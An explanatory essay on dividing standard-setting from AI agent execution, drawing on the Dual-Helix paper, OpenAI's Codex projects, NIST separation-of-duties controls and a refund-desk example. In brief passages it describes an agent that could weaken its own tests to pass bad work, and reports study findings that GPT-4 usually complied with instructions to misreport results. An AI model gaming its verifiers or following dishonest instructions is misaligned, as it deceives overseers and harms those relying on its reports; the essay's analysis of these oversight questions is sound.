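# Separating the people who set standards from the AI agent that carries out the tasks

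## The two roles and the terms used to describe them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can open files, run programs and change things as well as write text. In organisations that give agents long or sensitive jobs, people often set the standards for the work and the agent carries it out under them. This division draws on the house rules of software teams and the internal controls of accountants, and the terms used to describe it come from both.

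*A Dual-Helix Governance Approach Towards Reliable Agentic Artificial Intelligence for WebGIS Development* (Guan, Cui and Juhász, 2026) gives the most explicit account of the division. The paper, which is about software for web maps, calls the two roles the Agent Builder and the Domain Expert. Their definitions are easier to understand for someone who has seen how an agent runs.

### An agent at work under house rules

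Suppose a small firm owns a program that prints its invoices. The program has grown into a single file of 2,000 lines, and the firm asks an agent to split it into smaller files without changing what it does. Under the firm's house rules, no file may exceed 500 lines, text goes in single quotes, and every test must pass before a change enters the shared copy.

A language model cannot do this alone, because it only produces text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore defines an agent system as one or more generative models plus "scaffolding software" that gives a model its tools. Engineers often call that software the harness. In the example, the harness sends the model the firm's request and a list of available tools. The model answers with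 a line of text requesting the invoice file, and the harness opens the file and returns its contents. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness makes it. This loop continues until the job is finished or the harness stops it.

Sources define "harness" and "scaffold" differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the standing instructions, tool descriptions and output format that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The broad sense, which covers both, is more useful for describing a division of labour, because the software that runs the loop can also limit what the agent can access. In this sense, as Anthropic notes, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

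The house rules reach the model through a context file, a text file of instructions that a coding agent reads when it starts work. Over 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, an open format for such files. Its sample file lists the commands for installing and testing a program, then a few style rules, such as using single quotes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a file named CLAUDE.md instead. It rereads the file every session because each session begins with an empty context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends fewer than 200 lines and rules concrete enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than a general request for tidy formatting. The same guide warns that the file is context, not enforced configuration, so a model that has read the 500-line rule may still break it.

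A skill covers one kind of task in more depth. Agent Skills' *What are skills* describes it as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which has a name, a description and instructions. The folder sometimes also holds scripts and reference material. The firm might write a skill for splitting large files, with the steps in order and a small script that counts lines. The agent loads only the name and description at the start, reads the instructions when a task calls for them, and opens the other files if it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Unlike such a guide, the firm's skill includes a script, which counts lines the same way every time, whereas a model's output varies from run to run.

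The firm is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent rather than the company that developed it. It can add two checks. The first is plan approval, which requires the agent to submit a plan and get a person's consent before editing anything. The second is to keep the tests that decide whether the work passes, called verifiers, where the agent cannot alter them. Where a verifier is kept matters as much as what it tests, since an agent that can edit the tests could get bad work through by weakening them. The house rules, the skill and the tests together make up the standards for the job.

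### The Agent Builder and the Domain Expert

Guan and colleagues argue that agents fail at professional map-making for structural reasons that a more capable model alone would not fix. Agents forget decisions between sessions, skip instructions and give different results on different runs. The paper proposes keeping facts and rules outside the model, in a "knowledge graph" of linked files under version control. The two strands of its "dual helix" are this external knowledge and the enforcement of behaviour, joined by skills. One rule file, for maps of COVID-19 cases, forbids colouring districts by raw case counts and requires cases per 10,000 residents instead. It also excludes areas with fewer than 50 residents, because their rates are unstable, and lists the skills each requirement applies to.

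The Agent Builder looks after this store. It works only in a "build phase", when it maintains the graph's structure, checks its integrity and creates new skills. It never carries out project tasks or writes project code. A person in this role acts as a systems architect who sets the project's boundaries rather than as a programming partner.

The Domain Expert takes over in the "execution phase". It rewrites code, processes geographic data and produces documentation on its own initiative, but it must stay within the builder's limits and may not change the rules. A person may approve or reject its plan beforehand. In the invoice program, the builder is whoever set the 500-line limit. If the agent has a 520-line file that is hard to split, it can report the problem but cannot raise the limit to 550. More generally, a builder sets and maintains the standards, and an executor is the agent that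 works under them.

The stated reason for keeping the roles apart is "context contamination", in which a model may mix up its different responsibilities or lose track of the rules over a long interaction. This is plausible because rules, code, error messages and the model's own earlier output all sit in one running text. In long sessions, harnesses also compress old material to make room, and earlier instructions may then drop out of the model's context, as AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering* reports from a talk by Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI.

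Guan and colleagues describe the separation of roles as a structural safeguard, not a defining component of the dual helix. A system could keep the external store of facts and rules, drop the two roles, and still fit the theory. The paper's experiments test the framework as a whole or remove kinds of content from it, but they never remove the role separation alone.

The builder may be a person or a model. One of the authors filled the role in the paper's refactoring project (refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does). For the COVID-19 maps, a model filled the role. It was given a prompt describing the job and a published article on the failings of pandemic maps, and it turned the article's advice into rule files. The paper also describes a system that can "toggle" between the roles, so the same terms cover two arrangements. A person and a model may each hold one role,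 or one model may hold both, with new instructions at each switch. A blog post, *Anthropic's Agent Harness Design Changed How I Think*, describes a design by Anthropic in which an "initializer" agent sets up a project and a "coding" agent continues it. The two agents have the same tools and system prompt, and only their initial prompts differ.

Switching may well reduce confusion, since each session can start from a text about one job, but it does much less to prevent errors of judgement. A model that misunderstands what makes a map misleading can write that misunderstanding into the rules as builder and then follow it as executor, and its work would pass every check against the rules. Giving one of the roles to a different party at least brings in someone who might disagree.

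### Three powers inside the builder's role

"Builder" sounds like one job, yet it contains three powers that different parties can hold:

- deciding what counts as good work
- writing the text of the rules
- approving changes to them

In the invoice firm, the owner might decide that the printed invoices must stay identical to the penny and that a newcomer should be able to read any file in one sitting. The agent, asked to draft a context file, turns the second requirement into a limit of 500 lines per file. A senior programmer reads the draft and accepts it. The agent then has authorship of the rule, and the programmer has authority over it, meaning the power to accept, reject or change it. The owner, rather than either of them, decided what the rule was for.

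Ordinary tools already shift some authorship from people to the agent. Anthropic explains that Claude Code has a command that drafts a CLAUDE.md file from the existing code, and a separate memory where the model keeps notes for its own later use. In its article on skills, Anthropic says it hopes to let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Evaluation goes further than drafting, because whoever judges whether a rule works is close to approving it.

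The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in the Dual-Helix paper. The Domain Expert may not modify the rules, but in the refactoring project the executing model wrote 98 new entries for the knowledge graph, 16 of them behavioural rules, and a person in the builder's role reviewed them. This is consistent with the prohibition only if the prohibition concerns authority over the rules rather than who writes them.

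OpenAI engineers divided the powers differently in a project that *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) sums up as "Humans steer. Agents execute." People turned user feedback into acceptance criteria. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the AGENTS.md file and the automatic checks that enforce the project's architecture. Agents also did most of the reviewing, and Codex often merged its own changes. People therefore still decided what was good, but they left the writing and much of the approving to agents, which is not clear from the word "steer".

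In *When Execution Is No Longer Human*, Dong (2026) uses "architectural power" to mean control over the systems and evaluation criteria that steer an agent, as distinct from the formal right to decide and the practical ability to get things done. Dong imagines a drug company whose departments share one research agent. The scientists want novel hypotheses, the finance department wants weak projects to end early, and the compliance staff want stronger evidence. Whoever sets the agent's instructions and criteria settles part of that dispute, perhaps without any mandate. Dong concludes that one group should not always control the prompts, tool permissions, memory, evaluation criteria and final approval. The example is hypothetical and the essay contains no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible wherever several departments depend on one agent. A firm with a single programmer would find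 it hard to divide control this way, so its choice is mostly about which power a person should keep.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the principle that no single party should both carry out and approve a sensitive action. Accountants faced a version of the problem it addresses long before there were AI agents. A clerk who can both enter a supplier's bill and approve the payment can invent a supplier and collect the money. *AC-5*, a guide from the security company UpGuard, applies the principle to anyone who could "both initiate and approve a sensitive transaction".

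SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, also includes this principle, as control AC-5. An organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, and then define access permissions that support the separation. Without those permissions, the separation would depend on everyone's good behaviour.

AC-5 addresses the abuse of authorised privileges, meaning harm by people who are allowed to use the system. It aims to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so one person acting alone should not be able to carry it out, though two could still conspire. NIST gives the example that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions, since they could otherwise grant themselves access and hide the evidence. Tarleton State University's *AC-5* covers preventing errors as well as abuse. *G.3.2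 Separation of duties*, from the P-SSCRM framework for managing software supply-chain risk, gives the example of barring contracted developers from moving their own code into the live system.

Dual-Helix role separation and separation of duties divide work differently. Guan and colleagues separate making the rules from working under them, to keep a model from mixing up its jobs. AC-5 separates powers that would be dangerous if one party held them all. An agent that cannot change the rules but approves its own output meets the Dual-Helix definition of an executor and still violates separation of duties.

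The next control in the catalogue, AC-6 on least privilege, helps when one model fills two roles. It limits users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", to the access their tasks require, and that wording is broad enough to cover an agent. It also requires people with access to security functions to use an unprivileged account or role for other work. NIST accepts a change of role instead of a change of account if it gives the same assurance that the permissions have changed. By that standard, a model given only a new prompt has not changed from builder to executor, because it can still write to the rule files. If the harness withdraws write access at the switch, the executor can no longer tamper with those files. However, the same model still supplies the judgement in both roles, and two copies of it can make the same mistake without colluding.

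## Two software projects in which people set the rules and a model did the work

Two published accounts are detailed enough to trace the builder's three powers through a whole project. The Dual-Helix paper describes how a small academic team had a model refactor an old mapping program. The other account describes a product that OpenAI engineers built from an empty folder without typing any of the code. Participants with a stake in the method wrote both accounts, and neither project had a comparison group.

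### Refactoring FutureShorelines

FutureShorelines is a web mapping tool for people who manage coasts. It combines detailed elevation data with US government scenarios of sea-level rise, so a user can see which land would flood, who owns it and where natural materials might stabilise the bank. The first version covered the Indian River Lagoon in Florida. The team then wanted a version for the Rookery Bay research reserve that would assess the site's vulnerability more broadly.

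The old code made that difficult. One developer and a scientist with no formal training in software had written it part-time, as a single JavaScript file of 2,265 lines. They had written values specific to the lagoon, such as its map boundaries and tidal reference levels, directly into the program's logic. The code that responded to the user's actions also calculated distance from the shore, so a change to one function could break the other. The program had no automated tests. The researchers estimated that restructuring it by hand would take 80 to 120 hours.

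They decided that the coastal modelling in the new version had to be separate from the interface, so that the tool could move to a new region without breaking. One of the paper's authors took the builder's role. The executor was gpt-5.2, an OpenAI model, running inside the code editor Cursor. The rule store began with 28 entries, including the team's published method for mapping floods, the project proposal and notes on the software libraries involved. Its behavioural rules included a limit of 500 lines per file and compliance with WCAG 2.1 AA, a published standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities.

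The agent had to write a plan before changing anything. Its first plan would have restructured the program by overwriting the original code, and the person rejected it. The agent then revised the plan to build the new version in a separate directory, and the team approved it. A limit on file length could not have caught this problem, since a plan can overwrite a working program and still keep every file under 500 lines.

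The work took four sessions over three days. The agent first read a 598-line background document and turned its methods and requirements into entries in the store. It then compared the old file with the rules and recorded the program's peculiarities, such as a custom fallback for loading map tiles. Next it wrote six modules covering the settings, map, charts, data, interface and main program. The framework rejected plans that broke a rule, such as the limit on module length, before the agent could carry them out. Finally, the agent wrote the documentation and checked its own work against the accessibility standard.

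While the agent was writing the modules, the person intervened seven times without writing any code. Among other things, they pasted error messages back to the agent, pointed out parts of the interface that had stopped working, and noticed that the land parcel layer was missing. Planners choosing a site need that layer to tell whether the land is public or private.

The project depended on a person looking at the running program and noticing what was wrong. This job is closer to testing than to the builder's job as the paper defines it, and it belongs to neither of the two named roles. A person had to do it because the old program had no tests that could have flagged a vanished layer, and a rule about how to organise code does not cover what the map should display.

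### What the FutureShorelines figures can show

The researchers measured the code before and after the refactoring.

| Measure | What it captures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical lines of code | Number of statements, however the text is laid out | 1,086 | 555 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Number of independent paths through the code, which grows with every "if" and loop | 126 | 62 |
| Maintainability index | A score out of 100, calculated largely from size and complexity | 59 | 66 |
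| JSHint warnings | Suspect passages flagged by a program that checks JavaScript | 51 | 1 |

A comparison like this can show that the code changed in the intended direction, and by how much. The program lost about half its statements and half its branching, and those counts don't depend on anyone's opinion of the result. The four rows are not all independent, however, because the maintainability index rises when code gets shorter and simpler, so it partly repeats the first two.

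All four measures also describe only the form of the code, not whether the map still works. Deleting a feature lowers the line count, so if the person had not noticed the missing parcel layer, the first two figures would probably have looked slightly better.

The comparison is even weaker evidence of what caused the improvement. The rule store, the split between builder and executor, the approved plan, the seven interventions and a capable model were all present together. The model might have halved the file if someone had just asked it to split the program into modules. Almost any method could also have greatly improved code that two people wrote part-time, without tests. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the gains in this project from the person's help with debugging, so they ran a further experiment without a person. Showing that the separation of roles caused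 the gains would have required a second run with the same model, rules and human help, but with one role doing everything.

The time saved is also uncertain. The figure of 80 to 120 hours is an estimate for work that nobody did, while "four sessions over three days" gives only the calendar time and leaves out the hours a person spent preparing the rules, reading plans and testing the map. The researchers say that setting up the store takes significant time and expertise, which may not be worthwhile for a small job.

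### An OpenAI product with no code written by hand

The OpenAI project began in late August 2025 with three engineers and an empty repository, the shared store that holds a program's files and their history. Its motto was "Humans steer. Agents execute.", and no person was allowed to write any code. In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo explained this rule by saying that agents should be able to do everything an engineer does if they are to work inside companies, and that an engineer who refuses to write code has to find a way to get the agent to do the work.

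OpenAI's Codex agent created the initial folder structure, settings and formatting rules, guided by a few existing templates. It also wrote the first version of AGENTS.md, the file containing its own instructions.

Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half, the work went ten times slower than it would have by hand. The engineers concluded that the agent lacked tools and structure. When a task failed, they asked what was missing, split the task into smaller pieces and had Codex build whatever it needed for the next attempt.

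For an ordinary change, an engineer described the task in a prompt, and Codex wrote the code and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the shared version. Codex reviewed its own work, asked other agents to review it and revised it until they approved it. A person could also review the pull request but did not have to.

New rules came about in a similar way. Lopopolo gave the example of an alert caused by a missing timeout, the setting that stops a program from waiting forever for a reply. An engineer could tell Codex to add the timeout and, in the same message, to update the reliability documentation to require one for every network call. The engineer would decide to make the rule and what it should require, and Codex would write it down.

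After five months the repository held about a million lines. The team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and had grown to seven engineers. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimated that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, though again there was no handwritten version to compare it with.

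Neither the line count nor the number of merges measures quality. The FutureShorelines team counted halving a program's size as a success, so a million lines cannot be an achievement in itself. The million lines include documentation and internal tools as well as the product, and the engineers sometimes had Codex rewrite functions that programmers usually take from public libraries. Codex also copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the results until they moved much of that work into written principles and automated checks.

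Birgitta Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, made a more basic criticism in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*. She observed that the measures OpenAI described all serve internal quality and maintainability, and she found no account of verifying that the product does what it should. She also noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

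The first point can be partly answered. According to Lopopolo, Codex could launch the application, reproduce a reported bug, and record one video of the failure and another of the repair. But the same agent made the repair and the recordings, and the article doesn't give the number of faults that reached users. In a later talk, Lopopolo said that tests of the finished application were weak at first because the agents lacked the tools and instructions to download, open and inspect it. That supports Böckeler's criticism, at least for the early months.

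It is also hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of better models. At the end of December the team was merging about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Lopopolo told Latent Space that when the engineers came back from the holiday they had a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the rate rose to between five and ten with no other work on the repository. The newer model is the most likely reason. This fits poorly with the Dual-Helix argument that structure matters more than capability, although the new model was working with four months of accumulated structure and might have done much less without it.

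Model changes also made work for the builders. GPT-5.3 could run slow commands in the background and was less likely to wait for them, so the team spent a week reworking its build system, the software that assembles the program, until builds finished in under a minute. Standards that suit one model may need revising for the next, even when the people who set them still want the same things.

### From supervising sessions to filing tickets

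By early 2026, the engineers' attention was limiting the project. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, report that an engineer could usually manage three to five Codex sessions at once before losing track of them. They responded with Symphony, a program that watches a task board and keeps an agent running on every open ticket that is not waiting for another ticket. People then described tasks and judged results instead of directing sessions.

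Kotliarskyi, who built Symphony, describes a large job in *Building Symphony*. The team wanted to move its code from a homemade framework to a standard one. The first ticket asked an agent to analyse the code and write a plan. After the plan was reviewed, Symphony created a tree of more than 20 tasks, and agents started on each group as the one before it finished. People chose the goal, and agents planned and divided up the work.

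The change also let more people start work. A product manager and a designer could file feature requests themselves and receive a package to review, which included a video of the feature running in the product. Agents also filed tickets when they noticed possible improvements outside their current task. The team could evaluate and schedule these later, and agents then picked up many of them.

Some OpenAI teams merged six times as many pull requests in their first three weeks with Symphony. That is a large rise, but it covers a short period and only some teams, and it counts changes of any size. Engineers also lost the ability to correct an agent halfway through a task, and sometimes the result was not at all what they wanted. Kotliarskyi's remedy was a ticket status called "Rework", in which a person rewrites the description and the agent starts again from scratch, avoiding its old approach.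 Discarding work is practical when it took little effort to produce, provided that someone recognises that it is wrong.

Engineers still handled ambiguous problems and work that needed strong judgement in direct sessions. Lopopolo told Latent Space that turning a sketch of a new product into something usable took a lot of steering, and that he interrupted the agent most during the hardest refactorings. He also warned against assuming that the method applies generally, since the team had started with an empty repository. FutureShorelines was a refactoring of old, tangled code, so seven interventions in a program of modest size fit his experience with refactoring fairly well.

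Kotliarskyi also tried Symphony on a simple to-do application with none of the usual preparation for agents. One agent had a ticket to manage the project by checking the board and filing feature requests in an endless loop, and other agents carried out the requests. The result was "total chaos", with agents breaking each other's work and struggling to get a working copy of the program. Kotliarskyi blames the lack of a good engineering setup. That is plausible, but people had also stopped deciding what to build, so we can't tell whether the chaos came from missing standards or missing direction. The trial was a single informal run, meant mainly to test whether Symphony could handle the load.

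### Who held the three powers

People decided what counted as good work in both projects, but they drew on different sources. The FutureShorelines team could take much of its standard from existing documents, including its own flood-mapping method and the accessibility rules. At OpenAI, most of the standard was in the engineers' heads. Lopopolo described the work as drawing out what each engineer thought good software looked like, and treated the agent's mistakes as signs of a requirement that nobody had written down. Such a standard is never complete at the start, so the builder has to keep adding to it throughout the project.

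The two projects differed less in authorship than their accounts suggest. Codex wrote OpenAI's rules from the first file on, and the model at FutureShorelines added 98 entries, more than three-quarters of the final store.

The larger difference was in approval. A person reviewed the entries that the FutureShorelines agent added, whereas OpenAI's engineers could reject or reverse any rule Codex wrote but did not have to read it before it took effect. Nobody could overrule the engineers, but on a given day they might not know what they had allowed. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had often lost track of the state of the code. At one point someone had replaced the tool through which Codex operated the application, and he had no idea because Codex kept working. The team met for 45 minutes every day, largely to tell one another what had changed.

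Scale explains much of this. One person can read 98 short entries, but seven engineers who each merge five to ten changes a day produce 35 to 70 daily, and reading them all properly would leave little time for anything else. Lopopolo compared his position to leading an organisation of 500 people, where a manager looks at a sample of the code to see which teams need help. Most human review at OpenAI therefore happened after changes had merged. The team was stricter about releases. A person still prepared each one, and someone had to approve a smoke test (a quick check that the application's main functions work) before it went out to users.

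## Deciding which decisions people keep

OpenAI's engineers let Codex merge code without a person's review, but someone had to approve each release. The difference makes sense because the team could reverse a bad merge before it reached users, while a bad release reached them immediately. An organisation that gives an agent other kinds of work also has to choose which decisions people keep. This will be easier if it considers each decision separately than if it asks whether the agent is trustworthy in general.

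### Four questions about each decision

The first step is to list the decisions the job involves. "Handling refunds" is too broad an entry because it covers choices with very different risks. Someone who knows the job can follow a few real cases from start to finish and write down every point where the outcome could have been different. The list should also include rare decisions that didn't come up in those cases and those made before any case arrived, such as what the refund policy should be.

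Four questions then help to sort the list:

- Can anyone undo the decision?
- Can a verifier check it?
- How much would an error cost?
- Who has the knowledge to decide well?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists 11 characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. They include reversibility, verifiability, criticality (how severe the consequences of failure would be) and contextuality (how much background the task requires).

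In their examples, drafting an email is reversible but sending one is not. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) goes further and requires every act that software carries out on its own to be reversible. Goujon's model is conceptual and includes no measurements. A refund agent could hardly work under it, since a shop seldom recovers money paid out by mistake. A more workable rule is to require a stronger check before an irreversible act. Reversibility also helps only if somebody notices the error.

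A decision that no verifier can check may become checkable if people restructure the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only when someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it until each piece can be verified that way. For example, a shop has no program that can reliably tell whether a photo of a cracked vase is genuine, but it can ask the customer to return the vase and have the warehouse confirm the damage. The agent then only has to look up the warehouse's record.

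Either the person or the agent may have better knowledge for making a decision. A manager may know that a supplier shipped a faulty batch last week, which isn't in any record the agent can read. But Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that some information may be too complex for the user to understand, in which case the user's involvement adds errors the agent would have avoided.

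### Eight decisions at a refund desk

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund claims. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days for goods that arrive damaged and for unwanted goods that the customer returns. Eight decisions cover most of the work.

| Decision | Can the shop undo it? | Can a verifier check it? | Cost of an error | Who knows enough? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
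| What the refund policy should be | Yes, for future claims | No | High, since it affects every claim | The owner | A person |
| Whether a claim is within 30 days | Yes, until the case closes | Yes, against the order date | Low | Anyone with the order record | The agent |
| Whether to pay once the warehouse has confirmed a return | Rarely | Yes, against the warehouse record | The price of the item | Anyone with both records | The agent, up to a high limit |
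| Whether to pay up to £100 on a photo of damage | Rarely | Only in part | Low, unless it recurs | Agent or staff | The agent, within a daily total |
| Whether to pay more than £100 on a photo | Rarely | Only in part | High | Experienced staff | A person, on the agent's recommendation |
| Whether to pay a claim that the policy doesn't cover | Rarely | No | Moderate, and other customers may expect the same | A manager | A person |
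| Whether to refuse a claim | Yes, if the customer objects | In part | A wronged customer | Staff | The agent for missed deadlines, a person otherwise |
| Whether to close an account for suspected fraud | In part | No | High for an innocent customer | Fraud staff | A person |

The £100 limit comes from comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Suppose that 4% of the payments the agent would make based on a photo are wrong, that a reviewer catches half of those, and that a review costs £2 in staff time. Reviewing a payment then saves 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%, of its value on average. That equals the £2 cost when the payment is £100, so review is worthwhile above that amount.

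For returned goods, the error rate might be one in 1,000, because the warehouse has already inspected the parcel. The same reviewer would then save 0.05% of each payment, so review would save more than it costs only for payments above £4,000. These figures are invented, but a shop could estimate its own by having staff review a random sample of claims.

The calculation can mislead because it treats each error separately, while an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks. A hundred wrong payments of £90 cost £9,000. The limit on the daily total caps that loss.

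The arithmetic also fails where the loss isn't the shop's money. A customer who loses an account because of a false suspicion of fraud bears most of the harm, and the shop can't fairly weigh that harm against two pounds of staff time. The shop could easily reverse a wrong refusal, but many customers will give up rather than complain, and the shop never learns of those errors. A person therefore decides any refusal that depends on judgement. The law may also require a person's involvement in some decisions, regardless of the result in the table.

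### Grading the agent or the decision

Many published schemes give an agent a single grade for autonomy. Feng and colleagues define theirs by the role left to the user, and illustrate it with one agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model and its tools stay the same throughout:

- As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on request.
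- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, divides the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher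 ones.

A single grade is a useful label for a product, but it does little to help the shop decide which refunds need a person's approval. The shop's agent would count as having an approver, since it works alone until it reaches certain payments. The grade would stay the same if the shop raised the limit on photo claims from £100 to £10,000. The grade also leaves out who wrote the policy. Feng's levels describe how much a person takes part while the executor works, so an agent with only an observer could be working under very tight rules or almost none.

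Grades from different schemes don't match, either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, sorts schemes by whether they measure task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. In one scheme based on the agent's role, person and agent work as equals at level 3, while in Feng's scheme the agent already leads at that level.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and agents work together. The last comes closest to the builder's authority, which Feng's levels leave out. The scheme then combines the four into five levels, which loses some of the detail.

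The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, focuses on individual actions. It proposes an authorisation profile for each deployment, so a company that uses one agent in two workflows needs two profiles. The profile's seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, operating context, authority, technical controls, test evidence, monitoring, and sign-offs.

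The section on authority sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also contains a register of consequential actions, which lists why each one matters, whether it can be reversed, what checkpoint it must pass, who approves it and where disputes go. The refund table could serve as a first draft of this register, though the shop would have to replace "a person" with a named role. The Forum based its advice on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and does not report whether organisations that use the profile have fewer failures.

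There is sharper disagreement about how to choose which decisions people keep. Microsoft, which sells agents, argues that the choice depends less on how important the work is than on how clearly people have defined it. It considers work ready for an agent when there is a clear specification, a measurable definition of good results and feedback that doesn't need a person at each step. OpenAI gives more weight to the stakes. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, it advises developers to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person.

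The two positions disagree about a large refund on a confirmed return, which is well defined but expensive to get wrong. The calculation for the £100 limit suggests that each is partly right. A clear definition makes an error less likely and importance makes it more expensive, so the shop has to multiply the chance of an error by its cost. Microsoft's criterion works well until the amounts are large enough that even a small chance of error justifies a review.

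### Writing policy and seeing only exceptions

If people had to approve every refund, the agent would save little time, and reviewers with a long queue tend to stop reading. For agents that move money or change important records, Stack Overflow's reprinted article *Dispatches from O'Reilly* therefore recommends "governance by exception", in which people write the policy, software enforces it, and only cases outside the policy reach a person.

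The article's example is an agent that underwrites commercial property insurance with authority up to £10 million. The agent reads the documents for a £15 million building and proposes a quote. Separate software compares the proposal with the limit, blocks it and sends it to a senior underwriter, who can override the block, modify the proposal or abandon it. The senior underwriter no longer sees the routine £2 million cases.

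Such a policy has to describe a responsibility instead of a capability. "Can execute equity trades" is a capability. The corresponding responsibility in the article allows trades of up to $50,000 per order, only in shares that are easy to sell, with a maximum daily loss of 2%. As with the refund desk, it limits both individual actions and the total.

The agent's low confidence can also send a case to a person, but high confidence never extends its authority. The article treats the agent's confidence estimate as a rough signal because language models judge their own uncertainty poorly. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) adopts a similar principle in a mathematical model of delegation. It holds that authority should depend mainly on evidence validated by someone outside the system, not on the system's stated confidence.

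This approach suits the refund desk, where most claims are alike, but it catches only the exceptions that the policy's writers anticipated. If the policy underestimates flood risk, a £9 million building on a flood plain passes every check without being referred to the underwriter.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people who handle only the hard cases lose the practice that routine work gave them, and with it the ability to judge the hard cases. They suggest giving people some tasks that the agent could have done. At the refund desk, staff could decide a random sample of ordinary claims without seeing the agent's answer. This would keep them in practice and supply the error rates for setting the limits. It takes staff time, which the shop would have to protect when the desk is busy.

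### What people request when they can stay vague

A shop that governs its agent by policy could write explicit rules for each kind of claim, or it could just tell the agent to keep refund costs down. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how such a choice affects the honesty of the people giving the instructions.

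Participants did a die-roll task, a standard way of measuring dishonesty. They saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

The first study had 597 participants. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it. Some wrote rules stating which number to report for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose training examples from three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a broad goal on a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

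| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves, without a machine | about 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through training examples | about 50% |
| Through a broad goal | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, whichever form of instruction they had, and honesty among them was much the same as in the first study.

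The researchers think people are reluctant to cheat because they don't like to see themselves as dishonest. Someone writing rules has to spell out the lie, such as "if the die shows one, report six", while someone turning a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The researchers had predicted less honesty when people gave the machine examples or goals, but they had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules.

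The figure for broad goals may include some people who didn't mean to request a lie, because only the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial counted as honest and a person who moved it one notch counted as a partial cheat. The result held when the researchers reworded the labels, and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of the categories. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of participants with the dial cheated to the fullest extent, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

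In a third study, 390 people wrote free-text instructions, once for a language model and once for a human agent. This is closer to the refund desk, because most standards for language models are written in ordinary prose. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, which is similar to the result for explicit rules, so prose did not have the effect that the dial had. People also did not ask machines for more cheating than they asked of humans. In a later study based on a tax return, they asked machines for only slightly more, intending them to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%.

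Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they followed the instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that 42% of human agents complied when asked to cheat fully on the die rolls, compared with 93% for GPT-4, even though the humans earned a bonus for complying. On the tax return, the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4.

Adding a direct ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instructions helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Köbis and colleagues found this discouraging, because someone has to write such a ban for every task. All the models date from before 2025, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. The findings about how people give instructions depend much less on the model.

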